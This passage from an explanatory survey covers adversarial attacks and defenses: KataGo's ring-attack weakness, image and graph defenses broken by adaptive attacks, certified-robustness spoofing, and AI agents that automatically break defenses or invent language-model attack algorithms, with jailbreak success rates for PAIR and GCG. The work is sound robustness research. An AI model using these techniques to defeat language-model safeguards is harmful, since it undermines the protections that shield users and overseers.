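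The paper also describes earlier methods as too conservative for coupled disturbances. But those methods had not found the worst uncoupled attack, so they did not protect their agents even against coupled attacks, which are a smaller class. If they had prepared the agents for that worst attack, conservatism would have been their only drawback, as it was for the street trader who planned with a rectangular set.

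Agents trained in alternation with an adversary did no better. One had trained against uncoupled state attacks, yet a new attacker of the same kind cut its reward on the humanoid from 5,792 to 1,435. Liang and colleagues argue that the turns in alternating training are too short for either the agent or the adversary to learn a good response to the other.

GRAD instead adapts a method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which keeps a growing collection of policies for each side. It works in rounds:

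1. Play every agent policy against every adversary policy and record the average rewards in a table.
2. Find an equilibrium of that table, a pair of random mixtures from which neither side can gain by switching to another policy in its collection.
3. Train a new agent policy against the adversary's mixture, and a new adversary against the agent's mixture.
4. Add both to the collections and repeat until new policies bring almost no gain.

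Liang and colleagues prove that this procedure ends near an equilibrium of the whole game. Suppose each new policy comes within δ/4 of the best possible reply, and training stops when the two newest replies together gain less than δ/2. The best possible replies can then together gain less than δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/4 = δ. The proof assumes that training finds a nearly best reply, which the robot experiments call into question. It also assumes a finite set of actions, while the robots' motor commands are continuous. In the worst case, the procedure must add every possible policy before it stops.

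GRAD did better than WocaR-PPO on every task under both kinds of state attack, though it had trained only on coupled ones. It also led on all five tasks when the attacker's limit depended on the average of its last ten disturbances instead of the last one. GRAD's advantage over alternating training may come partly from longer training, since its agents trained for 10 or 20 million steps, depending on the task, and the alternating agents for 2 or 10 million. GRAD's scores are also upper limits on how well it would do against the worst possible attack. On the walker, coupled attacks did more damage than uncoupled ones even to GRAD, so the uncoupled attacker also failed to find the most damaging attack there.

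*TCRL* (2026) extends coupled disturbances to agents that must also keep a measured quantity, such as the number of safety violations, below a limit. It lets the permitted change between steps vary over time instead of fixing it in advance.

### A trained opponent for KataGo

The rules of Go define what an attacker may do, whereas engineers have to guess this for a robot. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores the consequences before each move. The amount of search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. KataGo learned by playing against itself (self-play).

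The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights, and each version of KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary trained against it. The adversary started with a random network, played only against KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during its search. It first played an early, weak version of KataGo, then moved on to stronger versions and deeper search as it started to win.

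The first adversary took 20.4 GPU days to train (a GPU day is one V100 processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

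Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The ring attack also works on the original program. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that the program is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU days, about 14% as much as training KataGo.

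The adversary loses to human amateurs, but its strategy is easy to imitate. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving the program nine free stones, a head start that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the ring attack against several other leading Go programs.

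### Why self-play left the weakness in place

KataGo had played millions of games against itself, with both sides trying to win, so self-play might seem to be a thorough search for weaknesses. Researchers have proved that idealized forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy does at least as well on average against any opponent as against the equilibrium opponent. This is a robustness guarantee in which A contains everyone who obeys the rules.

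The guarantee holds only at equilibrium, which practical self-play may never reach. For example, a program that learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its latest version learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Each version beats the one before but loses every round to an opponent that always plays the move that beats it. If the program instead learned to beat the average of all its past versions, its own average play would approach one third of each move, which no opponent can beat in the long run.

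In Go, self-play training corrects the network only in positions that occur. If neither copy of the program tends to build rings, misjudging them doesn't lose games, and the error can persist however many games they play. Similarly, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that playing an opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration. In effect, the designer assumes that future opponents will choose their moves without regard to the program's blind spots. That assumption may well hold for a person who has never studied KataGo, but it fails for an adversary trained against a copy of it.

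The ring attack is a clear counterexample to some researchers' expectation that this problem would fade as players became more skilled. They argued that strong play in real games becomes more transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

### Three defenses against old and new attacks

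From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the hardened networks for another 1,155 GPU days, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later networks with more than twice as much of this training, along with two defenses of their own. For the first, they alternated between training a defender and an attacker for nine rounds, and the defender played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had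 suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness, because a network could learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe and then misapply it to large groups.

All three did well against the original attack. The networks that had trained on ring positions never lost to it, the nine-round defender lost at most a few percent of games to the attackers it had practiced against, and the transformer lost 2.5% at 512 visits. Newly trained attackers produced very different results:

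| Defended program | Program's visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same program, same attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Same program, "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same program, same attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
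| Nine rounds, next attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same program, same attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained "atari" attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained "stall" attack | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's row looks like an exception because that program was trained with only 563 GPU days, and because the attacker's total includes the 2,223 GPU days used to train the original adversary. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took about 409 more.

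The other totals also include inherited training, so they overstate the compute an attack requires from someone who already has an earlier attacker. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU days to train, but 3,378 of those went into the 2023 attacker it started from. The last step took 293 GPU days, or 0.7% of the 41,511 used to train the network it defeated. KataGo's developer had added positions from two more of Tseng and colleagues' attackers to the training data a few months earlier.

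More search helps the defender, but how much depends on the attacker. The nine-round defender lost 81% of its games to the "atari" attacker at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and training the attacker further did not improve its results. The next attacker in the original series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A tester who had tried only the "atari" attack at 4,096 visits would have judged the nine-round defense a success. The defense also made the defender somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, it lost 66% of games to the KataGo network it started from.

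Nearly all the successful attacks use rings. The exception is the "gift" attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about these experiments, KataGo's developer noted that the "atari" attack and the attack on the transformer are still ring attacks, and doubted that the differences between variants mean much. Humans find the variants about equally easy to defend against. An amateur can stop them almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. The networks had seen many rings in training without learning a rule that covers rings of other shapes and sizes.

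Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design does not cause the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might avoid it. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers as a defense. Tseng and colleagues describe the result as more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. The official KataGo project released its first version with transformer support in July 2026 and announced in August that self-play would soon switch to transformers because they are stronger and more efficient. The 78% loss rate is a reason not to assume that transformers will fix the weakness, although the 2024 transformer had too little training for that rate to predict how the new networks will perform.

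### Training with populations and toward equilibrium

These results don't contradict the theorem about equilibrium, because nobody had trained these programs to reach one. Both Go papers suggest that methods that train against a population of varied opponents, such as PSRO, or methods that aim directly at equilibrium might do better. Methods that aim at equilibrium have beaten professional poker players and scaled to the board game Stratego, whose game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. But victories over people are limited evidence of robustness, since KataGo was already stronger than any human when the first adversary beat it.

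The robot results partly support population training. Under coupled state attacks on the humanoid, WocaR-PPO lost 66% of its unattacked reward and GRAD lost 50%. The nine rounds of Go training, a cruder relative of PSRO, also reduced the program's vulnerability without eliminating it. The separately trained attackers failed at high visit counts, where the original adversary had beaten the undefended program 97% of the time.

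The computing required is an obstacle to going further. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Training nineteen attackers from scratch, each with as much computing as the original ring attacker, would take more than the whole training of the May 2024 KataGo network. Adapting old attackers takes far less computing, but it tends to produce similar attacks. All nine attackers in the series targeted rings, and the researchers found the "gift" attack only when they started from an early adversary that had not yet learned the ring strategy. A population of attackers that all use variations on one attack would give little protection against another.

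Tseng and colleagues are somewhat hopeful because defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources. Faster ways of producing varied attackers might yield a collection large enough that training against it also protects against other attacks. The researchers also suggest a defender that continues to learn during use. KataGo did not change while its attackers trained against a copy of it, and such training would be less useful against a program that changed in response to its attackers.

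*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports a similar test on a language model trained in a game against an attacking model that tries to draw harmful answers from it. The trained attacker succeeded on 55.6% of targets against the original model and 11.3% against the defended one. The success rate of PAIR, an established attack that also writes readable prompts, fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. The success rate of GCG, a different kind of attack, fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%. The defense was designed mainly for readable prompts, and it worked best against attacks that resembled its training partner.

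Even an exact equilibrium strategy has a guarantee only in the game for which it was computed. A strategy computed for ordinary poker has no guarantee against an adversary that removes some of a player's available actions, because the rules of poker don't allow that. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents against such an adversary, mostly in small versions of poker. One of the five training methods was neural fictitious self-play, in which agents learn to respond to the average of past opponents in order to approach equilibrium. The agents were brittle under all five methods, and further training did not restore their performance. Carefully chosen removals were 2.2 times as effective as random ones in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times as effective in a related game with 5,531.

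## Image classifier defenses tested with attacks older than the defense

KataGo's developers hardened their program against the one attack they knew, and a newly trained adversary beat it. The same thing has happened many times to researchers who defend image classifiers. They also published the accuracy they expected each defense to keep under attack, so later attackers could measure how wrong those figures were.

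An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often invisibly to a person, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Attackers usually find one by following a gradient. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that is large when the network thinks the correct label y unlikely for the picture x. The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply. The attacker starts from the original picture and repeats

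x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y))),

which moves every pixel by a small step α in its harmful direction. Proj then trims any change that exceeds the budget ε. Most of the results below are for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color pictures of ten kinds of object, with ε = 8/255, or about 3% of a pixel's full range. An ordinary network labels about 95% of these pictures correctly, but under this attack its accuracy falls to zero.

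### Detectors that no attacker had tried to evade

Because attacked images were hard to classify correctly, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors against three attackers. The first did not know there was a detector, the second knew every detail of it, and the third knew its design but had to train a copy on different data.

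Two of the detectors used a neural network trained to tell attacked pictures from natural ones. On handwritten digits, they caught 98.5% and 98% of the first attacker's pictures. The second attacker treated the classifier and detector as a single network with an extra label for "adversarial" and ran the usual attack on it. This attack succeeded every time against both detectors, with changes only 10% to 13% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. The third attacker succeeded 98% of the time.

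Some detectors did badly even against an attacker who was not trying to evade them. One that took the classifier's inner layers as input caught 99% of the images made by two older, weaker attacks. When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of the resulting images and also rejected 28% of natural images.

Another detector picked up a real statistical difference between natural and attacked digits. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the border of the picture, where natural digits are almost always completely black and existing attacks had left faint marks. The designers had relied on a trait of existing attacks, and an attacker can avoid the detector by leaving the border alone.

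### Gradients that mislead the attacker

A defense can also defeat gradient attacks by making the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this "obfuscated gradients". They examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness to white-box attackers without proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

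Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues ran the picture through the real defense but calculated the gradient as if each jump from 0 to 1 were a smooth ramp. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide an attack over many steps.

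An even cruder substitute works against defenses that clean up a picture before classifying it. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, g(x) looks much like x, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if g did nothing:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z) at z = g(x).

This trick defeated both JPEG compression and PixelDefend, which runs a long calculation to turn each picture into a more typical one. PixelDefend's designers had dismissed attacks that compute gradients through this calculation, partly because the gradients tend to shrink to nothing or grow without limit. They claimed 46% accuracy under attack, but the trick reduced it to 9%.

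The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. The stronger version creates new attacks against the current network at every training step, and it kept 47% accuracy under attack. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training reportedly kept 80% accuracy, but its training used an attack that worked poorly against the encoding. A better attack cut accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% from adversarial training alone.

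The designers' own results gave reason to doubt their white-box attack. A black-box attack, using pictures made to fool a different network, reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, now compares white-box and black-box results before it runs its main tests.

Defenses that clean the input image remain popular, though researchers are now more likely to test them with attacks that account for them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression and added noise as protection for AI agents that look at web pages. Against attacks prepared without knowledge of the defense, accuracy was 40.0% with compression and 39.6% with noise. Against attacks that took the defense into account, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%.

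### Averaging over the defender's random choices

Several of the 2018 defenses altered the image at random. One resized it and added a border of random width before classifying it. Its designers prepared attacks against a small, fixed set of these random patterns, and the strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed attacking a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step and averaged the gradients. This reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

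Their method, expectation over transformation, uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If t is the random transformation and t₁, …, tₙ are n draws of it, then

∇E[L(t(x), y)] = E[∇L(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇L(tᵢ(x), y).

A small invented example shows why averaging matters. Suppose a defense flips a coin and shifts each picture left or right before classifying it. The attacker can change two pixels, by amounts u and v between −1 and 1. Let m be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any wrong label, so that the attack succeeds when m is negative. Suppose that

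- after a left shift, m = 2 − 4u + v;
- after a right shift, m = 2 + u − 4v.

An attacker who plans for a left shift chooses u = 1 and v = −1. This gives m = −3 if the picture shifts left but m = 7 if it shifts right, so the defense appears to stop half of all attacks. Flipping a new coin at each step does not help an attacker who looks at only one flip at a time. He raises u and lowers v after a left shift and does the opposite after a right shift, so equal steps cancel out on average.

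The average of the two formulas is m = 2 − 1.5u − 1.5v, which is lowest at u = v = 1. With these values m = −1 after either shift, so the attack always works. The attacker can find the right direction for both pixels without knowing the exact average. If he averages the gradients from ten flips, he gets it whenever each shift comes up at least three times, which happens 89% of the time. With 30 flips, he gets it more than 99.8% of the time.

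In the earlier game with two doors, a hidden coin protected the prize half the time because no single guess was right for both outcomes. Here a single change to the image works for both outcomes, so hiding the coin doesn't help. Athalye and colleagues' attacker knew how the defense made its random choices but never saw them, so even an oblivious adversary could break these defenses. The defenses' designers had shown only that randomness stops an attack aimed at one or a few outcomes.

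Randomness can still make an attack harder. One of the detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the label changed. Their first attempt to evade it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of attacked pictures. They then averaged the loss over many copies of the network, each with random parts switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed changes about five times larger than usual, though still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

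*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defense against attackers who can see only the classifier's scores. It systematically distorts the direction attackers infer from those scores, because averaging removes noise but not a consistent bias. The defense held up better than two rival defenses against averaging and one other adaptive attack. However, two attacks are a limited test, and an attacker who worked out the distortion might be able to correct for it.

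### Adaptive tests that did not fit the defense

The early failures led more designers to test their defenses with adaptive attacks. Almost none did in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests were good enough by attacking thirteen defenses from three leading conferences. Designers had already tested most of the thirteen with adaptive attacks, but the researchers circumvented them all. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

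Some designers stopped their attacks too early. The ensemble diversity defense, for example, combines several networks and trains them to disagree about which wrong label is most likely. Its designers reported 48% accuracy against attacks of only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and taking 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%, and repeating a different kind of attack a few times reduced it to zero.

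Other designers borrowed an adaptive attack from an earlier paper, but an attack adapted to one defense is static when reused unchanged on another. The detector in *The Odds are Odd* adds noise to a picture and checks how much the classifier's scores change. Its designers knew that attackers can average over noise and tested an attack that did so, but that attack still maximized the classifier's confidence in a wrong label. This produced abnormally high scores, which made the attack detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed the attacked picture until its scores matched those of a natural picture of a different object. The detection rate fell from 71% to between 10% and 17%, and to zero once they also averaged over the noise.

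A third defense gives each label a code and trains a separate network to predict each digit of the code. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at ε = 0.5, and mistook the decline in accuracy with increasing ε for a sign that the robustness was real. But when pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same plain gray. No classifier can then do better than 10% on ten equally common labels, so the attack must have been failing. Tramèr and colleagues found that unstable arithmetic was spoiling the gradients. When they removed that part and made a few standard improvements to the attack, accuracy at the usual budget fell from 57% to under 5%.

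| Defense | Claimed accuracy under attack | Remaining accuracy | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
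| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The first two rows are for ImageNet, which has larger images and is harder to classify, and the attack budgets vary between rows. Mixup inference kept more accuracy than most defenses, but only because it was added to an adversarially trained network that scored 42.5% without it.

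Tramèr and colleagues broke every defense they chose, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so their result does not show that every defense of the time would have failed. The 2018 result is better evidence of how common the problem was, because it covers nearly all the eligible papers from one conference. In both years, the original evaluations had overstated the defenses' robustness. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already found that combining several weak defenses does not make a strong one.

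### The same mistake with graphs

Researchers kept using static attacks to test defenses for graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as scientific papers that cite each other. An attacker can mislead these networks by adding or deleting links. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 49 defenses and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. The usual test was to attack an undefended network and then feed the altered graph to the defended one.

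They chose seven popular defenses before running any experiments and designed attacks for each. Robustness, measured over a range of budgets, was on average 40% lower than under the usual test. Almost half the defenses did worse than an undefended network. Two kept some advantage in certain settings, but a smaller one than their designers had reported.

One of the seven, Jaccard-GCN, deletes links between items that have little in common, because earlier attacks tended to add such links. An attacker can evade it by linking only similar items, and Mujkanovic and colleagues had a working attack after about half an hour. SVD-GCN, which took them three days, keeps only the broad structure of the graph, and this removes most of the links that older attacks add. Their attack on it favored links that fit the broad structure, many of them to items that already had a lot of links, and reduced accuracy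 to 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

The lesson has spread slowly, and *GPromptShield* (2026) still describes adaptive attacks on graphs as "a proposed new robustness evaluation standard". It explains the defenses' failures the same way: designers pick a property that separates added links from original ones, and the attacker then adds only links that look original by that property.

### Standard attack suites

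If designers cannot be relied on to attack their own defenses well, someone else can supply the attack. AutoAttack is a fixed collection of white-box and black-box attacks that users don't need to tune. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on it, after a large study in which AutoAttack lowered almost all of the designers' published robustness figures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that nearly all image classifiers without special training for robustness fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the standard tool.

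Defenses have improved since 2018. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard correctly labels 93.68% of unaltered pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones, compared with 47% under attack for the best surviving defense of 2018. The leaderboard entry was trained with adversarial training and 300 million additional synthetic pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench is 42.66%.

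However, a standard attack suite is also static, so designers can tune a defense until it passes. *RobustBench* therefore invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. It does not accept defenses that make random choices or run an optimization loop for each image, because AutoAttack could easily overestimate their robustness.

MeanSparse, the second entry for CIFAR-10, shows how large the remaining error can be. It adds a step to a trained network that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but 73.10% under an attack that replaces the added step with a smoother one when calculating gradients. On CIFAR-100, the same replacement lowers its score from 44.78% to 42.25%. These errors of two or three percentage points are small compared with the 50 points that some defenses lost in 2018 and 2020, which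 suggests that AutoAttack is fairly reliable for adversarially trained networks without unusual parts.

A test suite can miss much more when breaking a defense takes an attack designed for it. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defenses, but they point out that SVD-GCN would partly pass if the test left out the graphs made to attack SVD-GCN.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes the opposite complaint, that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong. At the usual perturbation budget, AutoAttack changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. But AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors, so this result resembles the 98% detection rates of 2017. It would support the complaint only if the detectors also caught an attacker who knew about them.

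### AI agents that break defenses

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defense needed its own attack, but they also found that the necessary techniques already existed. An attack still needed a skilled person willing to read the code and choose among those techniques, and AI agents can now do some of that work.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can break image classifier defenses. It includes 51 working implementations of defenses from published research and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to write a program that alters the pictures without exceeding a set limit on the changes. A defense counts as broken if the altered pictures reduce its accuracy by more than half.

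In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, the best agent for the research code broke 11 of the 51 defenses. Software problems caused much of the difficulty. This agent got only 31 of the defenses to run in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22, and no agent broke any of the 16 that used an outdated programming library. The agent also never found the right fix for a defense with obfuscated gradients. In the final version, published that July, a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the research defenses. All the agents together broke 37% of the research defenses and 87% of the simplified ones.

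Attacking a defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At that price, it makes little sense to assume that attackers won't adapt, even if most attempts fail. Published attacks on some of the defenses could have helped the agents, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not noticeably improve its results. AI models have become much more capable since mid-2025, so the success rates probably understate what agents can do now.

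Agents have since moved from applying known techniques to devising their own. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help developed attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper argues that anyone proposing a defense should at least test it against this kind of automated research. Designers can do this before they publish, since they already have working code and can run the same agents an attacker would.

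## Certified image classifiers and the limits of their certificates

The evidence for the defenses in the last section depended on which attacks people had tried. Other researchers looked for classifiers they could prove robust no matter who chose the attack. For several years, randomized smoothing was the only such method that worked on images as large as ImageNet's. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best guarantee that the usual form of the method allows.

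### A vote among noisy copies

Smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label a picture x, g adds random noise to every pixel, runs f on the result, repeats this many times with new noise, and returns the label that f produces most often. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation σ on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Since nobody can calculate f's exact label probabilities for a large network, Cohen and colleagues estimate them from samples:

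1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability that f gives this label. The method of calculation ensures that the bound is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p is above ½, report the label with the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

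Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normally distributed number falls with probability p. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the candidate gets 90,300 of the 100,000 votes. The lower bound is then about 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The certificate guarantees that g gives the same label to every picture x′ whose distance from x is less than 0.64. Distance means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so the guarantee covers a ball around x.

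The proof looks for the f that would be easiest to attack among all those that fit the votes. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The most vulnerable f turns out to be one that separates its labels by a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. After the move, the candidate's share of the votes is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

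which is above ½ as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). In the example, a move of 0.4 could reduce the share from 90% to 68%, but the label would stay the same. An f with a flat boundary is always possible, so the votes alone can't justify a larger radius.

Because the proof makes no assumptions about the structure of f, it applies to networks far too large for methods that analyze each layer. The main costs are time, since certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, and accuracy, since noise hides detail. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, where certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that g labels correctly with at least the stated radius:

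| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

These radii are small. A change of distance 1.0 can turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255 each. Taking more samples enlarges the radii only slightly. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound p is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ.

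The certificate holds even if the attacker knows f, σ and the whole procedure, because g is defined by probabilities and not by particular random draws. But the proof does assume that the output of the defender's own classifier, f, is independent of earlier inputs and outputs, as Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. An f that returned one label for its first million calls and another label from then on would receive large certificates that soon became false.

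The program used in practice to approximate g also differs from it, because the program takes fewer samples to save time and abstains if the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the vote nearly even, so that the program often abstains. The theorem guarantees that g's label won't change within that radius, but not that the program will return a label.

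### What lies outside the ball

A certificate guarantees that the label stays constant inside the ball, but the label may be wrong, and an attacker may already have produced the image at the center. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same label with probability 0.75. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify each of its answers, right or wrong, to a radius of 0.34.

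Distance is also a poor measure of how different two pictures look. An ImageNet picture, at the usual size, has 150,528 numbers. Adding 0.04 to each brightens the picture by an amount that is hard to see, but it moves the picture by 0.04 × √150,528, or about 15.5, which is five times the largest radius in the table.

The choice of distance matters even for an attacker who makes only tiny changes to pixels. Cullen and colleagues give the rule for converting a radius from one distance measure to another. For an image of n numbers, a radius of R guarantees protection against an attacker who changes every number by up to R/√n. On CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072, the radius of 0.64 covers changes of about 3/255 per pixel value, well below the 8/255 that researchers usually allow in tests. On ImageNet, the same radius covers less than half of one brightness step. The theorem that Cohen and colleagues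 proved holds in all these cases, but it doesn't guarantee protection against every invisible change.

### Certificates for the wrong label

Attackers who can leave the ball can also look for a picture to which the classifier will give a certified wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) called the result a "spoofed" certificate in *Breaking certified defenses*. Their Shadow Attack takes 400 noisy copies of a picture and changes the picture so that f gives the copies the same wrong label. The attack does not limit the total distance between the original and the changed picture. To keep the change inconspicuous, it penalizes sharp differences between neighboring pixels, large shifts in the average of any color, and changes that affect one color more than another. The resulting change is mostly a smooth lightening and darkening of parts of the picture.

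The attack always found a wrong label for pictures on which the smoothed classifier didn't abstain. A version that could change only brightness succeeded 98.5% of the time. The average certified radii were as follows:

| Dataset | Noise σ | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
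| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked pictures got larger radii on average. That is true on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is true only at the lowest noise level, and by a small margin. To save computing time, they tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet picture, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

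Certificates that don't rely on noise have the same weakness. CROWN-IBP calculates, layer by layer, how far a change of up to ε per pixel could move the network's output. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, about 33% of attacked images got a wrong label and a certificate, compared with 28% to 29% of unaltered images that got the right label and a certificate.

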